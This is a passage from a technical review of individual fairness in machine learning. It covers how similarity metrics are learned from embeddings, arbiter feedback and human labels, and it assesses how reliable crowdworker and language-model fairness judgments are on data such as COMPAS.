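Most later applications use FACE on text, where a program can create comparable examples by swapping words. In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) used embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. For detecting toxic comments, they swapped identity words, so that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" became comparable. For predicting a person's occupation from an online biography, they swapped male and female pronouns. For both tasks, they deleted the 25 directions in which the embeddings of the swapped texts differed most, and trained a classifier to be fair under the resulting metric.

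Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, used the same kind of metric to correct a trained classifier's outputs by moving the predictions for nearby texts closer together. The table gives balanced accuracy, then consistency, which is the share of test texts for which swapping words leaves the prediction unchanged.

| | Toxic comments | Occupations |
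|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.7%, 62.1% | 84.2%, 94.2% |
| Trained directly on swapped texts, no metric | 79.5%, 76.3% | 84.1%, 97.4% |
| Yurochkin and Sun, with the FACE metric | 79.1%, 77.3% | 84.3%, 97.7% |
| Petersen and colleagues, with the FACE metric | 80.3%, 84.4% | 83.4%, 98.8% |

Training with the metric was hardly better than training on the swapped texts, and for toxic comments the difference was well within the variation between runs. A metric should have the advantage on words left out of the swaps. The tests cover some of these, since each training run on toxic comments used only 25 of the 50 identity words in the test. But the tests measure consistency under swaps much like those that defined the metric, so they can't show whether the metric is accurate for other differences between people.

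The method of Petersen and colleagues ignores large distances, which suits a metric learned from comparable examples. In a smaller test on the sentiment of words and names, they also enforced the fairness inequality for every pair. One such setting had 89.4% accuracy, while their own method kept 95%. Nearly all the pairs for which their method violated the inequality were words far apart under the metric, and none were two names.

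*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar metric on credit data to certify how far a network's outputs can differ between similar people. The metric ignores directions taken from models that predict each sensitive feature, so it doesn't need comparable groups.

### Representations and graphs

A Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance after a linear map. Learning a fair representation, which means transforming the data that describe people before anyone makes a decision about them, is therefore also metric learning.

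Lahoti and colleagues learn a linear map, z = Vᵀx, from a fairness graph, which links any two people whom a judge considers equally deserving. They choose V to keep linked people close together and each person close to their nearest neighbours in the original data. A weight γ between 0 and 1 balances the two aims. The solution keeps the directions in which these pairs differ least, whereas FACE deletes the directions in which comparable people differ most. The two methods give the same matrix if γ is 1, the graph consists of equal-sized groups with every member linked to every other, and both methods keep the same number of directions.

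The graph can be sparse. In one experiment, Lahoti and colleagues linked US neighbourhoods that had similar safety ratings from their residents, and predicted which neighbourhoods were violent. On neighbourhoods held out from training, the score for agreement between the predictions for linked neighbourhoods was 68% with all the available ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. Accuracy fell because residents' ratings and crime records often disagreed. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood, which may have biased the graph.

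Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) had earlier used a nonlinear map in *Learning Fair Representations*. They describe each person by the probabilities of belonging to each of several prototypes, or typical cases, with higher probabilities for closer prototypes. The algorithm learns the prototypes and a weight for each feature, aiming to preserve information about the person, predict the outcome well, and make the average probabilities equal for the protected group and everyone else.

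This also produces a metric. The final prediction is a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, one for each prototype, so two people's predictions can differ by at most the statistical distance between their lists of probabilities. Every predictor built on the prototypes is therefore fair under this distance, and some choice of scores reaches the maximum difference. But the fairness information behind the metric is a requirement on group averages, and no one has judged whether any two individuals are alike. *iFair* (2018), an earlier method by Lahoti and colleagues, also learns feature weights, and its representations were fairer when the protected attributes had weights near zero. In their 2019 paper, they argue that weights learned this way fall well short of the socially agreed metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

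### When relevant and irrelevant traits are entangled

Deleting an irrelevant direction also deletes part of any relevant direction that overlaps with it, and the closer the two directions are, the more of the relevant one is lost. In the college example, two uncoached applicants whose scores differ by 10 end up only 6 apart. Understating the distance is safe, but the college loses information about ability.

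Correlation between relevant and irrelevant traits within the comparable groups is more dangerous, because FACE assumes that they vary independently there. Suppose that applicants with three more weeks of coaching gain 4 points from it, but also tend to be 2 points better for other reasons. The differences within groups are then 6 points and 3 weeks, or (6, 3), and FACE deletes that direction. Two applicants who differ only through coaching, by (4, 3), end up 0.9 apart when their distance should be 0. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two traits always change together in these groups.

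Nonlinear relations are a further problem. If three weeks of coaching add 4 points to a low score but only 1 point to a high one, the irrelevant differences point in two directions, (4, 3) and (1, 3). Deleting one compromise direction leaves errors for both kinds of applicant, and deleting two puts everybody at distance 0, because there are only two features. Mukherjee and colleagues rely on the neural network to prevent this, because embeddings often turn curved relations into straight ones. Lahoti and colleagues derive a nonlinear version of their method but do not test it.

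### Recent work on text embeddings

Research in 2025 and 2026 has treated the same problem as one of "concept erasure", which means removing a trait such as gender from embeddings. This work usually starts from texts labelled with the trait, whereas FACE starts from comparable groups. A leading method, LEACE, changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the trait. The change is linear apart from a shift, so the Euclidean distance between the changed embeddings is again a Mahalanobis distance between the original ones.

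Both kinds of entanglement also occur here. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reviews evidence that linear erasure also removes information needed for the task, and develops a method that keeps more of that information while still preventing any linear classifier from recovering the trait. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover the trait after linear erasure, and calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. If a trait is recoverable, texts that differ only in that trait can't all be at distance 0, so the metric overstates some distances.

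*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that these methods remove a trait across the whole dataset, ignoring the task label. A linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still predict it among painters, if the gender differences among painters and among accountants point in opposite directions and cancel out. The paper proposes a constraint within each category of the task. This resembles the use of income labels in the EXPLORE experiment, which compared men and women within the same income class, and it depends just as heavily on the categories being fair.

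Other systems use an embedding as the metric without any fairness labels. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) measures the similarity of medical exam questions by their text embeddings, then presents similar questions to a language model together so that it answers them consistently. Using an unedited embedding to compare people is risky. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) plotted BERT embeddings of painters' and accountants' biographies, and each profession split into two clusters by gender. A metric taken directly from those embeddings would place a male and a female painter further apart because of their gender.

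## Can decisions be made fair without recovering the metric?

The methods so far estimate distances first, and the lender then uses them to make fair decisions. But a lender can be fair without knowing every distance. It only has to avoid treating any two of the applicants it deals with more differently than the distance between them allows, and it may be able to learn this from an arbiter who objects when it does. In other approaches, people provide constraints on particular pairs or a small sample of distances, and the guarantee is weaker.

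### What a reported violation shows

When an arbiter reports a violation, the distance between the two applicants must be smaller than the gap between their chances. A single report therefore rules out the metric that puts every pair of applicants at distance 1, even though that metric is consistent with any number of fair decisions.

If the arbiter names every violation, the lender also learns from the pairs the arbiter doesn't name, because the metric must allow those gaps. The lender can then bound a distance from above and below. Suppose the true distance is 0.30, and the lender always tries a gap at the midpoint of the remaining range.

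| Gap tried | Arbiter's response | Range left for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Violation | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.25 | No violation | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 0.375 | Violation | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Violation | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Ten trials would narrow the range to less than 0.001. However, every upper limit in the table comes from a decision that treated someone unfairly. A lender also has no reason to choose its gaps this way, because it sets people's chances with profit in mind. The methods below have to learn from whatever gaps arise, and their designers try to limit how many of those gaps are unfair.

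### An arbiter who names every violation

Gillen and colleagues study a lender that works in rounds. In each round, k applicants arrive, each described by p numerical features. The lender sets each applicant's chance of getting a loan, then draws one applicant to receive it. The expected return on a loan is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, but the lender doesn't know the weights and sees only the return on the loan it makes. This is a linear contextual bandit problem, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The arbiter then names every pair of applicants whose chances differed by more than the distance between them under the true metric, an unknown Mahalanobis distance, but doesn't say by how much.

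The lender could avoid all reports of unfairness by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. Gillen and colleagues therefore also bound the lender's regret, the total return it loses compared with a lender that knew the weights and the metric and always chose the best fair chances. Their algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Guess the distance between each pair of applicants, and estimate the return on each loan, erring on the high side where there is little evidence.
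2. Find the most profitable chances that are fair under the guessed distances. This is a linear program.
3. Draw the applicant, collect the return and receive the arbiter's reports.
4. If the arbiter reported a pair, record that the guess was too large. If the arbiter did not report a pair and its gap was exactly the guessed distance, record that the guess was not too large. For all other pairs, record nothing.

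The squared Mahalanobis distance between two applicants is a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix K, with weights that depend on the applicants' features. An existing search algorithm can therefore use the answers "too large" and "not too large" to improve its guesses. It makes only a limited number of large errors, whatever order the applicants arrive in.

Over the whole run, the number of pairs whose gap exceeds their distance by more than ε is at most

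O(k²p² log(p/ε)),

if the size of the matrix is treated as fixed. This doesn't depend on the number of rounds T. The regret is at most about k²p² log T + p√T, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, although this requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/T. If the lender already knows the weights, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so the √T is the cost of learning who will repay and not of learning the metric.

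The bound on violations is useful only over many rounds. With 10 applicants per round, 20 features, an ε of 0.01 and the hidden constants set to 1, it allows about 300,000 unfairly treated pairs. That is under 1% of the 45 million pairs in a million rounds, but more than all 225,000 pairs in 5,000 rounds.

The bank can do well by this standard and still have the metric wrong. In the earlier example, the bank's best fair choice was to give Ana, Ben and Chloe chances of 40%, 42% and 0%. The distance between Ana and Ben is 0.05, but a bank that believed it was 1 would choose the same chances, and the arbiter would have nothing to report. Gillen and colleagues prove that errors about pairs whose constraint doesn't affect the decision do not add to the regret. The error about Ana and Ben would matter to a second bank that reused the first bank's guesses and wanted to lend to Ana but not to Ben.

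The guarantee also covers only applicants in the same round, so two similar people who apply in different months may get different chances. Gillen and colleagues want the lender to be free to improve on its early decisions, and they note that no algorithm could guarantee both low regret and few violations if the constraint applied across rounds.

### An arbiter who names one pair

Finding every violation is hard for an arbiter, whose views also may not fit a Mahalanobis distance. Gillen and colleagues left both problems open. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) solved them for a slightly different task, in which the lender predicts who will repay in each batch of k applicants and then learns all k outcomes. The arbiter names only one pair of applicants whose predictions differ by more than the distance between them plus a fixed tolerance, or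 reports that there is none. The distances only have to be symmetric and non-negative. They can violate the triangle inequality and change from round to round.

The method turns each report into ordinary training data. If the arbiter objects that Ana's chance is too far above Ben's, the lender adds C invented records with Ana's features, labelled as defaults, and C with Ben's features, labelled as repaid. It then passes all the records to a standard online learning algorithm with no fairness constraint.

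To see why this works, suppose the arbiter objects when a gap exceeds the distance by more than α + ε. We can compare the lender with a fair rival, a predictor whose gaps never exceed the distance by more than α.

- On the reported pair, the lender's gap is larger than the rival's by more than ε, whatever the distance is. The lender's loss on the invented records is therefore larger by more than Cε.
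- On the k real applicants, the lender can do better than the rival by at most k.
- If C is (k + 1)/ε, the lender's total loss in any round with a report is therefore at least 1 more than the rival's.

Standard algorithms guarantee that the lender's excess loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the number of rounds with a violation should grow no faster than that either. The distance cancels out of the comparison, so the lender never needs to know it.

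In one version, the regret and the number of rounds with a violation are each at most (C + k)√(T ln N), where N is the number of classifiers the lender can choose from or mix. With 10 applicants per round, an ε of 0.1 and a million classifiers, this bound is about 446√T, which is more than T until T reaches about 200,000.

The argument about violations has a weak point. In rounds without a violation, the lender may do better than the rival, because the rival has to be fair in every round while the lender's current predictor only happened to be fair in that one. Enough of these gains could offset the losses from violations in other rounds. An earlier version of the proof did not account for this. The 2022 version corrects the error by assuming that the gains do not add up to an overall advantage, which Bechavod and colleagues consider plausible when the batches are large and similar. The bound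 on regret doesn't need this assumption.

If all the applicants come from one fixed population, the lender can eventually stop consulting the arbiter and use the average of its past predictors. With high probability, at most a share λ of pairs then receive predictions whose difference exceeds the arbiter's tolerance by more than λ. This λ shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

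Later work makes the setting more realistic. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022), a bank finds out whether people repay only if it approves them, and panels whose members may disagree replace the single arbiter.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any number of arbiters and a broad class of rules for combining their reports. The analysis then reduces to that of a single arbiter, who can differ from case to case. For example, if three arbiters would allow gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for some pair, a majority objects exactly when the gap exceeds 0.2, so the second arbiter decides. When the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants, Bechavod gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3) and violations of order T^(5/6) over T rounds. The share of rounds with a violation then falls as T^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold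 can take a million times as many rounds.

### Asking for the constraints in advance

A lender can ask people beforehand how it should treat particular pairs of applicants, instead of waiting for unfair decisions. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019), each stakeholder sees a set of pairs and chooses one of four answers for each: A and B must get the same treatment, A must do at least as well as B, B must do at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that is consistent with the answers, without estimating a metric.

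A stakeholder can require that an applicant with a better repayment history has at least as good a chance as one with a worse history. A metric can't express this, because it limits the size of a gap but not its direction. But no answer a stakeholder can give permits a small gap and forbids a large one. The answers also don't have to be consistent. If one stakeholder wants A to do at least as well as B and another wants the reverse, together their answers require equal treatment.

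Satisfying every answer exactly may be impractical, so Jung and colleagues add two allowances. The first is a slack, which is the gap any constrained pair may have without penalty. The second is a budget, which caps the average excess over the slack. The average weights each constraint by the share of stakeholders who asked for it. Suppose half the stakeholders say that Ben must do at least as well as Ana, but Ana's chance is 80% and Ben's is 50%. The gap is 0.3, so a slack of 0.1 leaves an excess of 0.2, and the pair adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the sum before averaging.

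The algorithm is a repeated game between two players. One raises the penalties on constraints that the current classifier violates. The other responds with the classifier that has the lowest error plus penalties, and finding it is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples. The final predictor picks at random from the classifiers played. With 5,829 people, the theorem guarantees an error within 0.10 of the best possible, and gaps at most 0.055 above what the allowances permit, after about 7.6 million rounds. When Jung and colleagues ran the algorithm on real people's answers, about 1,000 rounds were typically enough.

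They also prove that the average excess in the sample is close to the average for new people, if the sample contains enough people and enough judged pairs. This result doesn't protect any particular pair that nobody judged. If one pair in a thousand should get equal treatment and the classifier treats every such pair as differently as possible, the average excess is at most 0.001.

### Fairness on average over many sets of pairs

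Kim and colleagues also guarantee fairness on average, but over many overlapping sets of pairs. The lender receives the distances for a random sample of pairs, which may contain errors as long as they are right on average. The designer chooses a collection of comparison sets. One set might contain every pair made up of a self-employed applicant under 30 and a salaried applicant over 50. A predictor satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set S in the collection,

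average of |h(x) − h(x')| over S ≤ average of d*(x, x') over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

To enforce this for M sets, the lender needs about

log(M/δ) / (γτ²)

sampled distances, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that any set may contain, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million sets, each with at least 5% of pairs, a τ of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 34,000 distances. For a trillion sets it gives 61,000. The result holds for any metric, even one too complicated for any algorithm to learn.

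The algorithm adjusts the predictor in small steps. At each step it searches for a comparison set that violates the requirement. If it finds one, it reduces the violation; otherwise it reduces the prediction error. The search can take time proportional to M, unless the sets have a structure that an efficient algorithm can learn. Kim and colleagues show that some such structure is necessary to avoid this running time if one-way functions exist.

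The strength of the guarantee depends on which sets are in the collection. If the sets only compare whole racial groups, the average distance may be large, and a lender could favour unqualified members of one group over qualified members of the other. Narrower sets prevent this. When the pairs in a set consist of similar people, the guarantee also limits the gap for most individual pairs, and nobody has to know in advance which sets these are. For example, if the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.02, so no more than a tenth of the pairs can have a gap above 0.2.

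Kim and colleagues also show that much stronger guarantees are impossible. To protect M sets of pairs, an algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to log M, or its predictions will be little better than those it could make without any distances. A small sample therefore cannot protect every large set of pairs. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs and 2^499,500 sets of pairs. The logarithm of the number of sets is proportional to the number of pairs, so the lender would save little by sampling. A small sample also cannot protect every individual pair, because a pair outside the sample could be at any distance. For example, the hidden counterparts in Rothblum and Yona's construction would get no real protection, because they are too small a share of any set large enough for the guarantee to cover.

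### Comparing each person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, use neither an arbiter nor distances from experts. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, and treat the difference as a score for that person:

score of x = |h(x) − weighted average of h over the neighbours of x|.

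A high score identifies an individual whose treatment is inconsistent, whereas a fairness violation identifies only a pair. Adding the squared scores to the training loss also penalises inconsistent predictions.

The method still requires a measure of who is similar to whom, which Zhao and Ng derive from the features. They leave out sensitive attributes such as race, remove the directions in which the average features of different groups differ, transform the result, and link any two people whose straight-line distance is at most 5. Closer neighbours are meant to count for more, but in the main experiments the weights before normalisation range only from 0.975 to 1, so the average is almost unweighted. The resulting graph is used in place of the metric, but nobody has judged whether the people it links should be treated alike.

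Zhao and Ng prove that if every linked pair satisfies a fairness inequality, every score is small, but small scores don't guarantee that every pair satisfies it. For example, someone with a 50% chance can score 0 when their two neighbours have chances of 10% and 90%, even though each gap is 40 percentage points. A person with no neighbours also scores 0, and anyone's score can change when the comparison includes different people.

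On US census records, Zhao and Ng trained a model to predict high incomes and counted the people whose score exceeded 0.005. Their method left 18.1% of people above this level, with a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. Yurochkin and Sun's SenSeI method left 19.4% above it, with a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. A standard penalty on the gaps between linked pairs did about as well as the new method, at 18.0% and 73.5%. Even with the heaviest weight on the new penalty, linked people's chances differed by 0.20 on average, down from 0.26 with no penalty. Zhao and Ng present the score as a diagnostic, not as proof that anyone was treated fairly.

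### The cost of having no metric

Learning from reports takes a lot of an arbiter's time. Checking doesn't get easier as the lender improves and violations become rarer, because an arbiter must consider all 45 pairs among 10 applicants before reporting no violation. In the example where Bechavod and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee for the first 200,000 rounds, those rounds contain 9 million pairs, which would take 25,000 hours to check at ten seconds each. The methods of Jung and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues need people's judgments only at the start, but they offer individuals weaker protection.

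Another drawback is that other people can't inspect or reuse what the lender has learned. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision. With a public metric, a rejected applicant who knew another applicant's details and both their chances of approval could check whether the difference was fair, and critics could dispute how much weight the metric gives to factors such as postcode. Without one, the applicant has to ask the arbiter. Critics can challenge individual verdicts but not the rule behind them, which the arbiter may be unable to state.

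A second lender with the same task could reuse the distances that Kim and colleagues sample, or the constraints that Jung and colleagues collect, since neither depends on the first lender's decisions. Reports are harder to reuse because each one sets an upper limit on the distance between one pair of people, at the gap the first lender chose, and that limit may be out of date if the arbiter's standards have changed. The first lender could publish all its gaps and the arbiter's responses, and others could fit a metric to them using both upper and lower limits. That metric would be most accurate for the kinds of people whom the first lender had wanted to treat differently.

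## How good are the labels that people actually give?

The methods described so far mostly need an arbiter who is right, or wrong only slightly or at random. Ilvento assumes one who has no explicit biases and knows the field well enough to judge similarity. In practice, the labellers have mostly been crowdworkers and students. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) notes that recruiting many experts is expensive and impractical. Several studies use the same records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and helps US judges decide on bail. The news organisation ProPublica gathered these records, which cover people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

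### Learning a metric from ratings

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked people to rate 200 of these defendants. They recruited 29 people in the US who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Participants saw each defendant's demographic details and criminal history. They rated on a five-point scale how likely the defendant was to commit another crime within two years, then said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were.

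The survey did not ask who was similar to whom, so the researchers had to infer this from the ratings of risk. They compared three existing algorithms, each of which fits a Mahalanobis distance:

- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) treats each rating as a category. It pulls defendants with the same rating together and keeps the others out of their neighbourhood.
- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering (MMC) treats defendants with equal ratings as similar and all other pairs as dissimilar. It pushes the dissimilar pairs apart while keeping the similar ones close.
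- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning (LSML) uses the order of the ratings to build triplets. If three defendants have ratings of 2, 3 and 5, the first is more similar to the second than to the third.

The researchers fitted each metric to 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and repeated this ten times. The learned metrics were clearly better than Euclidean distance at predicting triplets, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest defendants. Wang and colleagues show these results only in a chart, but they give figures for a similar test of LSML on the COMPAS tool's own ten-point scores. Euclidean distance got 40% of triplets wrong, and the best learned metric 38%. For triplets with a large gap in scores, the error rates were 31% and 29%. The biggest improvement in any version of the test was 5 percentage points, and the results varied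 by 3 to 6 points between repetitions.

These scores measure how well a metric predicts ratings, not whether it is fair. Wang and colleagues assume that people follow a fairness metric and that their judgments encode it, so the raters must be individually fair. If the raters overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants, the learned metric would treat race as a relevant difference. The test would not expose this, because it compares the metric with more ratings from the same people. Participants also had a reason to aim for accuracy instead of fairness, since they gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for each that didn't.

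Even if the raters were fair, equal ratings would not show that two defendants are similar, because fair decisions set only a minimum distance between them. Participants also made different bail decisions after giving the same rating. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% of the defendants they rated this way and another to none.

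### Do raters treat like cases alike?

*On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) tests whether raters are individually fair. It uses predictions that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid collected from 400 crowdworkers, each of whom predicted whether 50 defendants would reoffend. The defendants came from the same pool of 1,000 from which Wang and colleagues drew their 200. Telukunta and Nadendla grouped defendants with similar descriptions and checked whether each worker made the same prediction for everyone in a group. No worker did so for every group, but most did so for 80–90% of the groups.

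Some of these lapses may be reasonable, because similar descriptions are not identical. The test also misses consistent prejudice. In the paper's examples, everyone in a group has the same race, so a worker could pass the test for every group by predicting that all Black defendants would reoffend and that no white defendants would. This is a realistic worry. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) cites a study in which crowdworkers predicting reoffending were as racially biased as COMPAS, and hiding the defendants' race made little difference.

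### What it costs to enforce people's judgments

Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants and asked directly whether the two people in each pair should get the same prediction. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the person had reoffended, and received no guidance about fairness. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints. For each student, Jung and colleagues then looked for the most accurate classifier that satisfied that student's constraints.

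With no constraints, the classifier was wrong about 32% of defendants. The error rose to as much as 50% under the constraints from the most demanding students, while other students' constraints made the classifier much fairer with only a slight loss of accuracy. The 50% figure somewhat overstates how much accuracy must be lost, because predicting that nobody will reoffend satisfies every demand for equal treatment and is wrong about only 46% of these defendants.

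The number of constraints explained part of the variation in error. When Jung and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.3 between the chances of each constrained pair, the correlation between a student's number of constraints and the error was about 0.69. But among students with about 16 constraints, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. When the researchers pooled all the constraints, allowing an average violation of about 25% brought the error back down to 32%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

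Some of this variation may come from the pairs rather than from the students' views. There are about 17 million possible pairs, so two students with separate random selections would rarely have judged the same one. The study therefore can't show how often people agree about a pair. Jung and colleagues also don't report asking anyone the same question twice, so it is unclear how consistent each student was.

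In 2026, Shah found a much smaller loss of accuracy using a softer penalty and tolerances based on people's answers. Training with these tolerances instead of a looser limit of 0.10 cut the share of similar pairs with too large a gap from 22% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. However, Shah had replaced two of the features used in the annotators' metric with COMPAS scores, so the distances in this test no longer represented the annotators' views.

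Removing violations can also make scores less informative without changing accuracy. Shah moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 50%, which removed all the observed violations and left accuracy unchanged, because each score stayed on the same side of 50%. But every score was now between 45% and 55%, so the scores gave very little information about how much defendants differed in risk.

### How often people agree

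Shah also measured agreement about similarity. Ten annotators judged whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly, for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.55 for the first set and 0.51 for the second. If annotators called half the pairs similar, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 77% of pairs.

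Agreement was lower on how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Shah put this question to 30 Black and 30 white respondents, who each judged 200 pairs that the fitted metric classed as similar. Kappa was 0.40 among the Black respondents and 0.43 among the white. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 3.9 percentage points, and the typical white respondent a gap of 6.3 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Individuals varied much more. When the limit was set at 90% acceptance instead of 50%, it ranged from 2 to 10 points for the middle half of the Black respondents and from 3.5 to 17.8 points for the middle half of the white respondents.

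People who know a system well, or are affected by it, may not agree any better. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a tool that helps screen calls to a child abuse hotline. When they compared pairs of cases, there was "little agreement" among the participants in most scenarios. The sample is too small to show whether the parents as a group disagreed with the social workers.

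People may also reject a similarity metric that researchers have chosen for them. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal records. In one pair, both defendants faced a violent non-felony charge and had 15 previous arrests, but one had one previous conviction and the other had two. An algorithm had labelled one member of each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal records called the different labels fair 54% of the time. Either they thought the small differences mattered or they accepted unequal treatment of similar people, and we can't tell which from their answers.

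Adding race, sex or age to the descriptions made no statistically significant difference to these ratings. But participants mentioned age in 66 written explanations, and in 62% of those they used it to justify a "fair" rating, often by arguing that a younger person has more time left to offend. Nobody used race to justify a "fair" rating. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity metric should take account of age and sex but ignore race, partly on legal grounds.

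Agreement seems to be higher when two cases differ only in a protected characteristic. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) used language models and word lists to rewrite online comments so that they mentioned a different demographic group. Crowdworkers agreed that more than 75% of the pairs deserved the same treatment from a filter for toxic comments. For the typical pair labelled by nine people, eight gave the same answer.

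Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, then took the 1,500 most contentious of these pairs and asked 1,000 new annotators to judge 20 each. For the typical pair, two randomly chosen answers now differed 56% of the time. The answers also varied with the annotators' age, politics and education. For example, the odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower for annotators whose education ended with high school than for those with a bachelor's degree.

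If this pattern holds for decisions about people, labels that mark a trait as irrelevant will be more reliable than labels that require weighing one relevant trait against another. That would favour methods such as FACE, which only require information about which differences to ignore. But content moderation is a very different task from bail or lending, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of label directly.

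### Are triplets more reliable than ratings?

Lahoti and colleagues think experts would find it difficult, if not impossible, to judge how similar two people are, and much easier to say which people are equally deserving. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones, but they used ratings because organisations often already have records of absolute judgments. Olson and colleagues call triplet queries reasonable to use in the real world, but tested their method only on simulated answers.

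Even if triplet questions are easier to answer, people may not answer them more consistently. The studies of COMPAS defendants used ratings, predictions or yes/no questions about pairs, so they can't show whether triplets are more reliable. To find out, researchers could ask the same people about the same cases using triplets and one of these other formats, then repeat the questions some weeks later.

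### Mistakes, disagreement and shared bias

More labels help only with some kinds of error, and we can't tell from a kappa of 0.55 which kind is present. Suppose again that half the pairs are similar. A kappa of 0.55 could arise because all the annotators have the same view but each gives the wrong answer, at random, 13% of the time. The majority of ten annotators would then be right more than 99% of the time. The same kappa could also arise if nobody makes mistakes, everyone agrees about 55% of the pairs, and the public is evenly divided over the rest. In that case, the majority label for the disputed pairs would depend on who happens to be on the panel, and with more annotators we would only measure the division more precisely.

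Repeating questions would help to distinguish these explanations, because people would contradict themselves if they were making random mistakes but not if they really disagreed with each other. Some of the disagreement is probably real. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people can reasonably understand it in different ways. Lerner and colleagues also found differences between age groups and levels of education, which can't be purely random error.

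Bias that most annotators share is worse, because it looks like agreement. Suppose 60% of potential annotators are prejudiced and call two similar applicants dissimilar, while the rest answer correctly. The majority is wrong in 73% of random panels of 9 and in 98% of panels of 101. A metric learned from these labels would overstate the distance between the two applicants, and the high agreement would make it look trustworthy.

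Researchers can at least prevent one group's views from dominating by accident. Lerner and colleagues trained a separate model on each demographic group's labels and combined the models' predictions by vote, so that a large group had no more influence than a small one. The combined model predicted the answers of eight out of nine broad groups significantly better than a single model trained on everybody's labels. These answers were what annotators thought the average American would say, not their own opinions. The single model's balanced accuracy was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

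The later studies support Jung and colleagues' finding that people differ widely in what they consider fair. They give less support to Wang and colleagues' assumption that raters are individually fair.

### Language models as arbiters

A language model could answer a million triplet queries for far less money than a panel of people. The available evidence on how good its labels would be is mixed, and it comes from related tasks, not from judgments of who is similar to whom.

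The most favourable result is from *AccessEval* (2025), which used language models to grade other models' answers for bias against disabled people. The graders' scores had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 with human ratings. However, the p-value for the highest correlation is 0.008, which suggests that it was calculated from only about eight data points.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how models and people judged whether a division of resources was fair. The models matched people best where people agreed, for instance when someone received a very small or very large share. They were therefore least reliable on contested cases, where an extra arbiter would be most useful. More capable models did not do better, and reasoning models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed with people less often than some smaller models did.

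In *LLMs on Trial*, Clarke and Shen (2025) tested 16 language models as judges in legal cases and found widespread inconsistency and bias. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Asking a model the same question many times would average out its random inconsistency but not its bias.

How well a model agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored this and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. GPT-4o would therefore seem a good substitute for a human arbiter if compared with the students, but not if compared with the judges.

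## Can anyone tell that labels are fair without already knowing the metric?

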